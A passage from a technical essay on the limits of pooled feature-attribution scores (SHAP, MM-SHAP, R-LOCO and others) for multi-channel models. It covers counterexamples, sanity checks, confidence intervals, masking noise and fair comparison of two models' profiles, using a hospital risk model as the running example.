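|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| R-LOCO, clustering the raw inputs | 89% | 74% | 65% |
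| LOCO, one average for all inputs | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |

R-LOCO does best, and the second row shows that most of its errors come from finding the wrong regions. The comparison with SHAP is less convincing because, by the formulas above, exact SHAP scores should get about 80% on the simple switch. Something other than the switch must therefore contribute to the reported 41%.

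On a real diabetes dataset, hiding the features that R-LOCO ranked highest damaged predictions more than hiding those chosen by the other methods. Clustering SHAP scores and averaging them within each cluster did no better than ordinary SHAP.

Like ordinary feature ablation, R-LOCO can miss reliance on a feature that overlaps with others. This remains true when the new models are trained to predict a model's logged outputs instead of the correct answers, because they can still get the same information from the overlapping features.

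### How far to trust the clusters

Different distances can produce different clusters, and some put different uses of an input in the same cluster. Amoukou and Brunel give the example of a model that outputs x₂ when x₁ is positive and −x₂ when it is negative. Squared changes in the output are the same in both cases, so clustering them can't separate the two uses. Adding the signed changes does separate them. Global Attribution Mapping also drops the signs, so it would group patients whose notes raise the risk score with patients whose notes lower it.

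The number of clusters is also partly a choice, because methods such as k-means return as many as the user asks for, even from pure noise. On the simple switch, R-LOCO's result barely changed between 2 and 20 clusters (96% to 98%), but real data may not have such sharp boundaries.

One way to check whether clusters are just noise is to repeat the analysis with small changes. *Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026) fits a simple model around each of 157 cars to explain their fuel consumption, then refits these models 100 times with slightly altered data and looks for cars that keep ending up in the same group. Another way is to compare models. In *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026), clusters from one classifier's SHAP scores also matched the scores of two others and recovered two planted subgroups. Such agreement makes it unlikely that the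 clusters are noise, but a cluster that appears in only one model may still be real, because two models can use the same inputs differently.

Rare uses are harder to find. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested SpRAy on sets of 1,000 images in which some groups had only ten members. When the misleading feature was a bright or dark background, SpRAy identified 19 of the 20 rare images. When it was a faint or bold watermark on photographs of faces, one group of 30 images that SpRAy marked as rare contained only six that were. When it was the person's gender, SpRAy produced no usable groups.

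Some clusters formed around incidental features of the data, such as a black bar across a few medical images. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender tried many settings and mostly drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional maps. They also knew which feature they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't would have found the same groups.

A use that occurs in one input in a thousand would appear only five times in a log of 5,000, and a clustering algorithm could easily put those five rows in a larger cluster or discard them as noise. The rows furthest from any cluster centre are therefore worth reading, as are those with extreme scores at either end of the range. If the hospital suspects a rare use, such as a response to one phrase in the notes, it can collect more inputs with that phrase and pool them separately.

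## Does a low pooled score show that a channel is unused, and a high one that it is used?

A model can depend on an input with a pooled score of zero, and it can ignore an input with a high one. A high-scoring input may also have nothing to do with the illness. If one laboratory test scored near zero in the hospital's profile, staff could therefore be wrong to stop ordering it. If age had a large share, they could be wrong to conclude that the model treats old patients as sicker.

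### Zero scores for an input the model uses

Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that it is not safe to drop a feature just because its mean absolute interventional SHAP score is close to zero. Their counterexample has two features whose values always lie on a ring in the plane. The first feature scores exactly zero at every point of the ring, yet the function clearly changes with that feature.

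They found this function by computer, and it has no simple formula, but a smaller invented example works the same way. The model is f = a(1 − 4b²), and the data consist of four equally common inputs:

| a | b | Output | SHAP score of a | SHAP score of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On all four inputs the output is simply a, but a scores zero every time and b gets all the credit. This is absurd for the first two inputs, which have the same b and opposite outputs. Here is the calculation for a in the first input, where the average output over the data is 0:

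- If a arrives first, b still comes from the data. Half the time b is 0 and the output is 1, and half the time b is 1 or −1 and the output is −3. The average is −1, so a changes the output by −1.
- If a arrives after b, the output goes from 0, the average over the values of a when b = 0, to 1. The change is +1.

The two changes average to zero. The output of −3 comes from combinations such as a = 1 and b = 1, which never occur in the data. The model's output for them affects no real prediction, but it determines half of the score and here cancels the real effect exactly. The same thing happens on the ring. SHAP fills in an absent feature with values from its whole range, which often moves the point off the ring, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the function's values off the ring so that the scores on it would be zero.

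Exact cancellation is unlikely by accident. Partial cancellation seems much more plausible, since training barely constrains a model's outputs for input combinations it never sees. A model can also be deliberately built to make such scores look harmless.

### What shuffling the columns guarantees

The remedy is to compute SHAP scores on every combination of values that each occur somewhere in the data, even if the combination itself doesn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a feature's score is zero on all these combinations, the output doesn't depend on that feature on any of them. The converse also holds. The combinations include every real input, so a feature that scores zero on all of them can safely be dropped.

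Nobody can check every combination in practice, so they recommend sampling them:

1. Shuffle each column of the data table separately, so that each row mixes values from different cases.
2. Compute SHAP scores for the shuffled rows, with the shuffled table also serving as the background data.
3. Average the absolute scores as usual.

In the example above, a quarter of the shuffled rows combine a = ±1 with b = ±1. On those rows a's score is −2 or +2, so its mean absolute score rises from 0 to 0.5, the same as b's.

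Real scores are rarely exactly zero, so a second theorem covers small ones. Suppose that the model has d features and outputs between 0 and 1, and that the mean absolute score of feature i on shuffled data is at most ε. Then there is a function g that ignores feature i and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\bigl[(f(X) - g(X))^2\bigr] < d^2 \varepsilon$$

The bound is reassuring in principle but loose. With 5 features and ε = 0.01, it allows a mean squared error of 0.25. A function that always returns 0.5 achieves that for any model with outputs between 0 and 1, without using any features. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(4d²), which is 0.0025 for 10 features and 0.0001 for 50. The bound describes the worst case, so the real error may be much smaller.

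The bound also applies to the average error over shuffled rows. If only one shuffled row in a thousand looks like a real patient, the average could be tiny while the error on real patients is large. The theorem for exact zeros avoids this problem because it covers every combination.

A third theorem gives the same kind of bound for KernelSHAP, the usual method for approximating Shapley values, with an extra term for finite-sample error. The bound holds even if the approximation is poor. Using it only requires shuffling the table before passing it to existing software.

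However, the scores now describe inputs that may be impossible, such as a newborn's weight with an 80-year-old's medical history. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) discusses a milder version, in which SHAP draws each absent feature independently, and warns that this produces even more impossible combinations than ordinary interventional SHAP. Column shuffling is more extreme because the inputs being explained already mix values from different rows. In the small example, all of a's new score comes from rows that never occur in the data.

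Shuffled scores therefore seem better suited to deciding whether to drop a feature than to describing what a model relies on in use. Even for dropping features, Bhattacharjee and colleagues say better methods exist and that they aim to give a common practice a sound basis. The method also suits tables of numbers better than text. Shuffling the hospital's notes word by word would produce nonsense, so the hospital would have to swap whole notes between patients.

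### Low scores for redundant inputs

A low score can also mean that another input contains the same information, as in the earlier example f = max(a, b), where both inputs are 1 and the reference is 0:

| Inputs present | Output |
|---|---|
| a and b | 1 |
| a only | 1 |
| b only | 1 |
| neither | 0 |

Removing both inputs lowers the output by 1, although occlusion gives each of them a score of zero.

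Shapley values handle this better, giving each input 0.5, but they still divide the credit. If ten inputs contained the same information, each would score only 0.1. In the hospital, a patient's heart rate might appear in the monitor data, the nurses' notes and the admission form. Each of those channels could look minor even though the model depends heavily on heart rate.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same effect in teams of AI agents. When the rest of the team could fully make up for the loss of any one agent, removing agents one at a time gave every agent zero credit. Shapley values gave each of the three agents a credit of 14/3.

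Real documents often repeat facts. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied questions about long documents with text, tables and charts. In their main sample, 19.5% of the questions depended on a fact that also appeared outside its marked source. A human review suggested the true figure was closer to a third. In 16 of the 30 affected questions, the copy was in a different form from the original, typically a sentence repeating a number from a chart. Pooling by channel would split the credit for such a fact between text and image.

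They measured this splitting with ContextCite, a method that removes random parts of a text and fits a linear model to the effects. When a fact had copies, the marked passage scored only about a third as much as such passages did when the fact appeared once. Its average rank among the passages was 13.0, compared with 2.7 without copies. All the copies together scored about as much as a single passage normally would. This suggests adding up the scores of redundant inputs, or treating them as a single input, before concluding that any of them is unimportant.

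### High scores for unused copies

Observational SHAP can give a high score to an input that the model ignores. In the earlier example, where f = x₁ and x₂ is an unused copy of x₁, it splits the credit equally, so both inputs look equally important in the profile.

The problem grows with the number of copies. If the data contained nine unused copies of x₁, each of the ten features would get a tenth of the credit, so the nine that the model ignores would together get 90%. Someone who wants to know which sensors the model needs should therefore check which version of SHAP their software uses.

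### High scores for inputs unrelated to the target

Even if the model uses an input, a high score doesn't show that the input is related to what the model predicts. In the earlier example, a model uses age to correct a patient's blood pressure, although age is unrelated to the disease. Haufe and colleagues also give a mathematical example of such a suppressor variable, from which we can calculate how large the scores can get.

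The target is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input, x₁, is the target plus random noise. The second, x₂, is only noise, but it is correlated with the noise in x₁. The best linear model subtracts some of x₂ to cancel part of that noise. If the noise in x₁ and x₂ has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the best model is proportional to

$$x_1 - c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}\,x_2$$

Suppose that both standard deviations are 1 and the correlation is 0.8, so the model is x₁ − 0.8x₂, and that it predicts +1 whenever the result is positive. If the noise is normally distributed, the results are as follows:

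| Inputs available | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| x₁ only | 84% |
| x₂ only | 50% |
| both | 95% |

The mean absolute SHAP scores are about 1.17 for x₁ and 0.64 for x₂, so x₂ has 35% of the total even though it predicts no better than chance on its own. Accuracy-based measures don't reveal this either, because x₂ does make the model more accurate.

Haufe and colleagues also list LIME and permutation importance among the methods that give suppressors high scores. They point out that a protected attribute such as race or gender can score high even if the model uses it only to remove the attribute's influence from other inputs, not to predict the target. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) adds that attribution methods can't be used to distinguish suppressors from confounders, which influence both the inputs and the target.

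*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concludes that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical relationship with the target. This requirement seems too strict for the hospital. If a fault in the records replaced every patient's age with zero, the risk scores would go wrong whether or not age is related to the disease.

Looking at one feature at a time can also miss real relationships. If an alarm sounds when exactly one of two independent switches is on, and each switch is on half the time, knowing the state of one switch doesn't help you predict the alarm, but knowing both lets you predict it perfectly. To find out whether a channel is related to the target, the hospital would have to test the relationship separately, using the channel both alone and in combination with others.

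### Checking a score by replacing the channel

The most direct check is to replace a channel's whole content and see how much the output changes. The hospital could swap each patient's notes for another patient's, keep the other inputs the same and compare the risk scores. Checking a single prediction this way takes only two runs of the model, but agents that act over many steps need longer tests.

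This check detects an unused copy. When f = x₁, replacing x₂ never changes the output, whatever x₂'s observational score. The check also shows that f = a(1 − 4b²) uses a. With b at 0, changing a from 1 to −1 moves the output from 1 to −1, and both input pairs occur in the data. Where possible, it is better to choose replacements that give realistic combinations, for example by swapping notes between patients with similar readings.

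Redundancy can defeat the check unless all the copies are replaced together. Yuan and colleagues tested this on questions that four models had answered correctly from six pages of a document. They first masked only the passage or chart marked as the source of the answer, and then masked every known copy as well. The table shows how many answers remained correct:

| Model | Answers tested | Source masked | Source and copies masked |
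|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, text only | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% |

Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the answers survived the first mask but not the second. For these answers, the usual test would have suggested that the model didn't need the fact. Masking random lines with the same total area changed only 3.7% to 10.1% of answers. The samples are small, and Yuan and colleagues deliberately chose questions with copies, so the percentages don't apply to documents in general. Some answers also survived the second mask because the fact was still visible in a figure or logo.

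Finding every copy by hand is slow, so they also used a model to search for passages that state the same fact. Masking the copies it found lowered the survival rate to 32–38% for three of the models. Masking all the annotated copies in equally large blocks lowered it to 20–24%. The search therefore found most of the copies that mattered, but not all.

Even a complete search can't show which copy the model read. In the max example, a model that reads a, and reads b only when a is missing, would give the same four outputs as one that always reads both.

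### Planting a channel of known influence

Another check is to train a model whose reliance is known in advance and see whether the scores reflect it. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, paired images of coloured digits with text records containing an unrelated number. They trained one classifier to predict the digit in the image and another to predict the number in the text. Both used the language model Gemma 3, and their accuracies were 95.4% and 100%. The image should therefore have a share near 100% in the first classifier and near 0% in the second. These are the averages over 100 inputs per classifier:

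| Method | Image share when only the image matters | Image share when only the text matters |
|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| KernelSHAP | 63.1% | 51.6% |
| MM-SHAP | 45.0% | 35.4% |
| InterSHAP | 91.2% | 2.0% |
| Counterfactual Modality Attribution | 87.7% | 4.8% |

The first method, which multiplies each input value by its gradient, gives the image most of the credit on both the image classifier and the text classifier. It looks accurate if tested only on the image classifier, so a planted test should cover each channel. MM-SHAP has the opposite bias and gives the text more credit than the image on both classifiers. Its image share differs by less than 10 percentage points between the model that needs only the image and the one that doesn't need it at all.

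InterSHAP and Counterfactual Modality Attribution (proposed by Hasić and colleagues) come close to the right answer. Both treat each channel as one player and report the interaction between channels separately. Random errors inflate MM-SHAP's absolute sums, which may explain much of the difference between its results and theirs.

These results cast doubt on some earlier findings. MM-SHAP gave LXMERT a text share of 51.5% on visual questions, which Parcalabescu and Frank called balanced. Here it gave a text share of 55% to a classifier that needs only the image. MM-SHAP may work better on LXMERT, but finding out would require a planted test on that model.

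SHAPE, the Shapley measure based on accuracy, was also misleading for the image classifier. It attributed 87.8% of the performance to cooperation between image and text, although the text was irrelevant. This is probably because the classifier failed when the text was missing, even though it didn't need the text's content. Replacing the text with text from another real record would avoid this problem.

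Hasić and colleagues also planted shortcuts that appear in only a few inputs. In one dataset, a small marker in the corner of the image indicated the digit 0 in 2% of cases. When the marker contradicted the rest of the input, the classifier followed it 83% of the time. On inputs where it did so, their method's average image share was 74.9%, compared with 39.6% on inputs without a shortcut. If such inputs made up 2% of a log and the rest had no shortcut, the mean image share would rise only from 39.6% to about 40.3%, so a pooled score can be accurate and still barely reflect a shortcut that decides some predictions.

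The hospital could test the scores by training a copy of its model to predict something that depends on a single channel, such as whether a laboratory value is above a threshold. If the laboratory results didn't then dominate the pooled scores, the scores for the real model would be hard to trust. A pass would support the scores less strongly than a failure would undermine them, because the real task probably depends on the channels in more complicated ways.

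### Randomising the weights

Scores that describe what a model has learned should change if that learning is erased. Sarpong and Commey describe two tests of this, both proposed by Adebayo and colleagues. One replaces the model's weights with random numbers, and the other retrains the model on randomly shuffled labels. Sarpong and Commey think a method needs to pass both tests, but that it can do so and still be uninformative.

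*Playing the network backward* (2026) applied the first test to three image classifiers and 565 photographs. It randomised nearly all the weights and compared each photograph's attribution map before and after. The table shows the average rank correlation between the absolute scores in the two maps. A value near zero means that the method is sensitive to the change in weights.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
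|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.013 | 0.148 | −0.003 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.207 | 0.277 | 0.272 |
| LRP (epsilon rule) | 0.341 | 0.250 | 0.165 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.075 | constant map | 0.131 |

The plain gradient does best overall, although it can give a score of zero to the only input that matters, as in the earlier example of a function that levels off. A good result here therefore doesn't show that a method is reliable, but a bad result is more informative. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a variant of LRP whose maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the original maps after the last three feed-forward layers of VGG-16 were randomised, so they contain almost no information about what those layers learned.

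The result also depends on how one compares the maps. On VGG-16, KernelSHAP's maps from before and after randomisation had a rank correlation of 0.075 but an edge similarity of 0.868. Their edges matched because KernelSHAP scored segments that followed the outlines in the photograph, which don't depend on the weights. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one type of map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after randomisation, but the rank correlation turned negative. The map's most important tenth of patches overlapped with the original top tenth by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

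These tests all compare maps of single images. For a pooled profile, the randomised model is probably most useful as a baseline. Suppose an input has eight text tokens and two image patches, all with values of similar size. A linear model with random weights would give the text about 80% of the attribution because eight of the ten elements are text. If the trained model's text share is also 80%, that figure is not evidence that the model learned to prefer text during training.

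But a similar profile doesn't prove that the scores are wrong, since a trained model may happen to rely on its channels in the same proportions as a random one. Comparing the attribution matrices row by row provides a further check. If the scores for individual inputs hardly change either, the method is probably responding to the data rather than the model.

### Repeating the analysis with another method

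Running a second attribution method is often the easiest check, but agreement means little if both methods share a weakness. For f = a(1 − 4b²), KernelSHAP approximates the same Shapley values, so it would reproduce the misleading zero for a. Integrated gradients with a reference of (0, 0) would instead assign the full score of 1 to a and 0 to b on the first input.

Agreement is more convincing when the methods treat absent inputs differently. Counterfactual Modality Attribution uses references made by editing images and texts until the prediction changes, while InterSHAP doesn't need such edits. Yet the shares they assigned to the image differed by only 3.5 percentage points for the image classifier in the study by Hasić and colleagues. KernelSHAP and MM-SHAP both estimate Shapley values for small elements, but their results differed on which channel mattered more.

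When two methods disagree about a channel, replacing its content and any copies of that content in a sample of real inputs can show which method correctly predicted the change in output. Choosing the more plausible profile instead would defeat the purpose of the check.

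## How many recorded inputs are needed, and how large is the error?

Suppose the hospital's profile gives the nurses' notes a share of 40%. That figure would be slightly different for another year's patients. It would also change slightly in a second run on the same patients, because most Shapley methods mask a random sample of subsets instead of every subset. Scoring more patients reduces the error from the choice of patients, but not always the error from the masking.

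### Variation between inputs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a language-model test as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. The same view suits a log of inputs. If a channel's share has a standard deviation of s across N independent inputs, the standard error of the mean share and its 95% confidence interval are

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad \text{mean} \pm 1.96 \times \text{SE}$$

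Parcalabescu and Frank report that MM-SHAP shares vary between inputs with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. One of their tests used 1,500 captioned photographs, which gives a standard error of 12/√1500, or about 0.3 points. When they later moved to larger models, the amount of computation required limited them to 100 inputs per dataset. With the same spread, the standard error would be 1.2 points.

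| Margin of the 95% interval | Independent inputs needed if s = 12 points |
|---|---|
| ±5 points | 23 |
| ±2 points | 139 |
| ±1 point | 554 |
| ±0.5 points | 2,213 |

A few hundred independent inputs are therefore often enough for a channel that is active in most of them.

Some pooled scores, such as a share of totals or a rank, have no simple formula for the standard error. The *bootstrap* works for most of these. It draws N inputs at random from the log, allowing repeats, and recomputes the pooled score. After about a thousand repetitions, the range of the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average.

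The robot example shows how it works. The camera scored ±2 on inputs 1 to 4 and 0 on input 5, while the battery scored 6 on input 5 and 0 elsewhere. Each resample contains five draws, and the result depends only on how often input 5 comes up:

| Draws of input 5 | Probability | Camera, mean absolute value | Battery, mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 2.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 41% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
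| 2 | 20% | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 3 or more | 6% | 0.8 or less | 3.6 or more |

The battery ranks above the camera in 26% of the resamples, so five inputs are too few to tell which channel ranks higher. If the log had missed input 5, the battery would have scored exactly 0 in every resample, and the resamples would have shown no uncertainty. An event that never occurs in N independent inputs could still have a true frequency of up to about 3/N.

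All these intervals are for one fixed model. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) points out that they omit the uncertainty from training, since another training run would produce a different model.

### Steps from the same episode

The formula above assumes independent inputs. Consecutive steps of a robot's task or turns of a conversation are usually similar, so each new one adds less information. If any two steps in an episode have correlation ρ, then E episodes of m steps carry about as much information as

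$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{E\,m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent steps. With 50 episodes of 200 steps and a correlation of 0.5, this is 10,000/100.5, or about 100. If s is again 12 points, the true standard error is 1.2 points, while the ordinary formula gives 0.12.

| Episodes | Steps scored in each | Total steps scored | Equivalent independent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 91 |
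| 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 364 |

Scoring ten steps per episode instead of 200 cuts computation by 95% and loses hardly any precision. Adding episodes improves precision much more than lengthening them. Neighbouring steps tend to be more alike than distant ones, so it makes sense to spread the ten steps across the episode.

The bootstrap has the same problem if it draws individual steps. It should draw whole episodes instead, which also removes the need to estimate ρ. For the hospital, this means resampling patients, since one patient may appear in the log every hour.

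Miller measured the effect on language-model tests that contain groups of related questions, using a *clustered* standard error, which accounts for correlation within each group. The clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test, so the size of the correction is hard to guess in advance. The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates clustered errors from a table with one row per item, a format that also suits pooled scores.

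### Noise from the masking

Sampling subsets adds a random error to every score. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) notes that basic Shapley sampling is unbiased, so its errors average to zero. The mean of signed scores over a log is also unbiased, but the mean of their absolute values is not. If an element with a true score of zero gets +0.01 on one input and −0.01 on another, its signed mean is 0 and its mean absolute value is 0.01.

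Those small errors add up over many elements. In an invented example, a model answers a question about a sound clip. The clip has 100 segments, all with a true score of zero. The question has 100 tokens, of which two score 0.5 each and the rest zero. The true audio share is 0%. Now suppose that every estimated score has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The mean absolute value of this noise is 0.01 × √(2/π), or about 0.008, so the totals are

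$$\Phi_{\text{audio}} \approx 100 \times 0.008 = 0.80, \qquad \Phi_{\text{text}} \approx 2 \times 0.5 + 98 \times 0.008 = 1.78$$

and the audio share is 0.80/2.58, or 31%.

More inputs do not correct the share, which is about 31% on every input. A million inputs would still give 31%, with a very narrow confidence interval around the wrong number. The signed audio total has a random error of about 0.1 on one input, which shrinks to 0.001 over 10,000 inputs.

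Parcalabescu and Frank sampled ten times as many subsets to illustrate single inputs. They thought this unnecessary for a whole dataset, "given that approximation fluctuations average out". Fluctuations do average out in signed scores, but MM-SHAP adds up absolute scores, so they can leave a bias. They also say that the number of subsets has very little effect on dataset-wide results. If that still holds with many more subsets, the bias in their data must be small. An easy check is to quadruple the number of subsets for a few dozen inputs and see whether the mean share changes.

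MM-SHAP also gives both channels roughly the same number of elements, so pure noise would produce a share near 0.50, which looks like balanced use. Morais and Fuentes found an audio share of 0.50 for one of their music models, MU-LLaMA, using ten random orders of the elements. The model's high audio scores were spread throughout the clips, and the negative scores were as strong as the positive ones. Either noise or actual use of the whole clip would produce this pattern. For their other model, Qwen-Audio, noise would probably have pulled the share of 0.23 up towards 0.50, so the true share may be lower.

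The amount of noise depends on the sampling method. A method that adds segments one at a time gives a score of exactly zero to a segment that never changes the output. Its noise comes from segments that raise the output in some combinations and lower it in others. KernelSHAP's regression can give a non-zero score even to a segment that never changes the output.

### Reducing the noise

The simplest remedy is more maskings. The noise falls with the square root of their number, so the bias falls slowly:

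| Maskings per input | Noise per score | Audio share (true value 0%) |
|---|---|---|
| as in the example | 0.01 | 31% |
| 4 times as many | 0.005 | 22% |
| 100 times as many | 0.001 | 7% |

Cappellazzo and colleagues used 2,000 subsets per input in their speech study because results varied more with fewer subsets, particularly for noisy recordings. Two sampling methods gave similar shares, which suggests that random variation had little effect but doesn't rule out a bias that affects both methods.

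*Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) approximates the model with a simpler function whose Shapley values are known, and estimates those values from the same random subsets it uses for the real model. It then uses the error on the simpler function to help correct the estimates for the real model. This made the estimates much more stable without more maskings, and it takes almost no extra computation if the value function treats the features as independent.

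A *null run* estimates how much of a total is noise. One way is to split the maskings into two random halves, score every element with each half, and take half the difference between the two scores. The true score cancels, leaving noise about as large as the noise in the average of the two scores. In the example, the absolute half-differences would add up to about 0.80 for each channel. Subtracting this from the totals leaves about nothing for audio and 0.98 for text, close to text's true value of 1.

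Squared scores allow a neater correction. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* estimates a version of SAGE with squared errors, where too few random draws bias each squared error upwards. To remove this bias, it estimates the same difference twice, from separate halves of the draws, and multiplies the two estimates instead of squaring one. The errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average. In simulations with 500 inputs and 20 draws, the 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time. The same method should work for the mean square of SHAP scores.

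Absolute values are harder to correct because |x| has a sharp corner at zero. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* replaces the corner with a smooth curve to get confidence intervals for the mean absolute score. However, these intervals describe the true relationship between inputs and outcome, not the behaviour of one model.

If there are few channels, treating each one as a single player avoids sampling. *Shapley in Context* (2026) does this for the risk sections of company filings, which have five headings on average. Five headings have 2⁵ = 32 subsets, so the language model that rates the risk can run on all of them.

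Even exact Shapley values are noisy if the model's output is random, such as a sampled answer. For language-model tests, Miller recommends using the probability of the answer where possible, and otherwise averaging several answers. He advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, because this changes the model's behaviour.

The best way to use a fixed amount of computation depends on the statistic. For a signed mean, let N be the number of inputs, B the variance between inputs, W the variance from one set of maskings, and K the number of sets per input. The variance of the pooled score is (B + W/K)/N. Doubling N halves this variance, while doubling K halves only the W/K term, so it is better to score more inputs. For a mean absolute value, it is better to score fewer inputs and mask each one more often, at least until the bias is small.

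### Adding uncertainty to a SHAP ranking

The φ-Table, which Kim and colleagues proposed in December 2025, reports signed coefficients that show direction and gives each one a standard error, a 95% interval and a p-value. It also reports the *fidelity* of the linear fit, which is the fraction of the variation in the model's outputs that the fit reproduces. A *stability* score shows how little the coefficients change across refits to bootstrap samples, with 1 meaning no change.

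Here are three rows from an example in which a model predicts house prices in California:

| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP | Coefficient | 95% interval | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median income | 0.534 | 0.780 | 0.761 to 0.799 | 0.990 |
| Average occupancy | 0.194 | −0.028 | −0.122 to 0.066 | 0.149 |
| Latitude | 0.141 | −0.609 | −0.640 to −0.578 | 0.980 |

Average occupancy has the second-highest SHAP score, but its interval includes zero and its stability is very low. The model uses this feature, but neither "higher occupancy raises the price" nor "higher occupancy lowers the price" describes how.

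Kim and colleagues tested the table on an artificial function with known effects. It always gave the right sign to features with a real direction, but it assigned a strong direction to features without one about 7% of the time. For seven real datasets, they kept the inputs, generated outcomes from a known formula and trained a model on each. The 95% intervals contained the reference coefficient at least 97% of the time on six datasets, but only 75% of the time on the California data. An interval can therefore be too narrow when a straight line describes the model badly.

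With the real outcomes, fidelity and stability often differed, and coefficients could be stable even when the linear fit was a poor summary. For a model of bicycle rentals, the fit reproduced only 40% of the variation, yet its coefficients had an average stability of 0.89.

The table's main gap is that its mean absolute SHAP values have no error bars. The intervals apply only to the coefficients, and they don't account for the chance that another sample would have put different features in the table. They also assume independent inputs. To build such a table from episodes, one would have to resample whole episodes and repeat every step, including the SHAP ranking, on each resample.

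### What the scoring costs

MM-SHAP runs the model 2p + 1 times for an input with p elements. Parcalabescu and Frank report that this took 2 to 15 seconds, depending on the model, for an image and caption with about 40 elements on an NVIDIA Titan X graphics card. At 15 seconds each, 1,500 inputs take just over six hours.

Larger models are much slower. In their later study of models with 7 billion parameters, scoring both an answer and its explanation took about 7 minutes per input on an NVIDIA A40, and about 25 minutes for models that process each image at five resolutions. At 25 minutes per input, 100 inputs take about 42 hours.

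More recent work still takes a lot of compute. With 2,000 subsets for each of the 1,321 test recordings, the 2026 speech study would need about 2.6 million model runs for one model at one noise level. *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning* (2026) uses less compute by testing reliance with four altered versions of each channel. It reports that each training stage of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 6 to 10 hours on an NVIDIA A100, but this includes both the training and the runs with altered channels.

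The number of model runs is easier to compare than hours on different hardware. These are the approximate numbers for one input with five channels and 200 elements:

| Method | Model runs per input |
|---|---|
| Four altered versions of each channel | 21 |
| One player per channel, all subsets | 32 |
| MM-SHAP, 2p + 1 subsets | 401 |
| Ten random orders of the elements | 2,000 |

Running MM-SHAP on every step of the 50 200-step episodes would take about 4 million runs. Scoring ten steps per episode, with each channel treated as one player, would take 16,000 and still give as much information as 91 independent steps, compared with 100 for scoring every step. This smaller plan would miss effects that cancel within a channel, so it is worth also scoring the individual elements of a few dozen inputs, with many more maskings per input.

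## How can the profiles of two models be compared fairly?

Suppose the hospital is considering replacing its risk model with a newer one. The nurses' notes make up 40% of the old model's profile and 25% of the new one's. The new model may rely less on the notes, but the gap could also come from different patients, a different way of splitting the notes into tokens, or a different random seed in training.

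### What has to match

A difference between two profiles is evidence that the models differ only if both profiles use the same recorded inputs, reference input, division of inputs into elements, attribution method and type of output.

The inputs are usually the easiest to match, because both models can run on the same log. Agents are an exception, since an agent's actions partly determine its next inputs.

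For SHAP, matching the reference means using one background dataset for both models, not each model's own training data. The same reference can still affect two models differently. A black image may resemble examples in one model's training data, if that data included missing photographs, and be very unlike anything in the other's. Replacing the photograph with one from another real record avoids most of this problem.

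Two models' input elements are hard to match when their tokenisers split text differently. One may keep "tachycardia" whole while another cuts it into four pieces, and sums of absolute scores can grow as the pieces get smaller. The same problem arises with images if one model uses 256 patches and another 1,024. To avoid it, one can define the elements independently of the models, for example as whole words, fixed regions of the image or one-second windows of sound. A masking method can then hide all the tokens of a word together. With gradients or LRP, which score tokens directly, one can add up the signed scores within each word before taking absolute values. Treating each channel as a single player removes the need to match elements, but misses effects that cancel inside the channel.

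The attribution method also has to use the same settings for both models. If the new model is slower and the staff use fewer maskings to save time, its scores will be noisier, which can shift its shares.

The two models' outputs may also be on different scales. If one model gives a risk from 0 to 1 and the other a score from 0 to 100, their raw attribution scores will differ about a hundredfold. Converting both outputs to probabilities fixes the units, but probabilities and logits can still give different profiles. Raising the logit by 1 moves a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 99% only to 99.6%. A channel that mostly affects patients whose risk is already extreme will therefore look less important if the attribution scores explain probabilities than if they explain logits. If there is no common unit, one can divide each model's attribution scores by the standard deviation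 of its outputs on the shared log.

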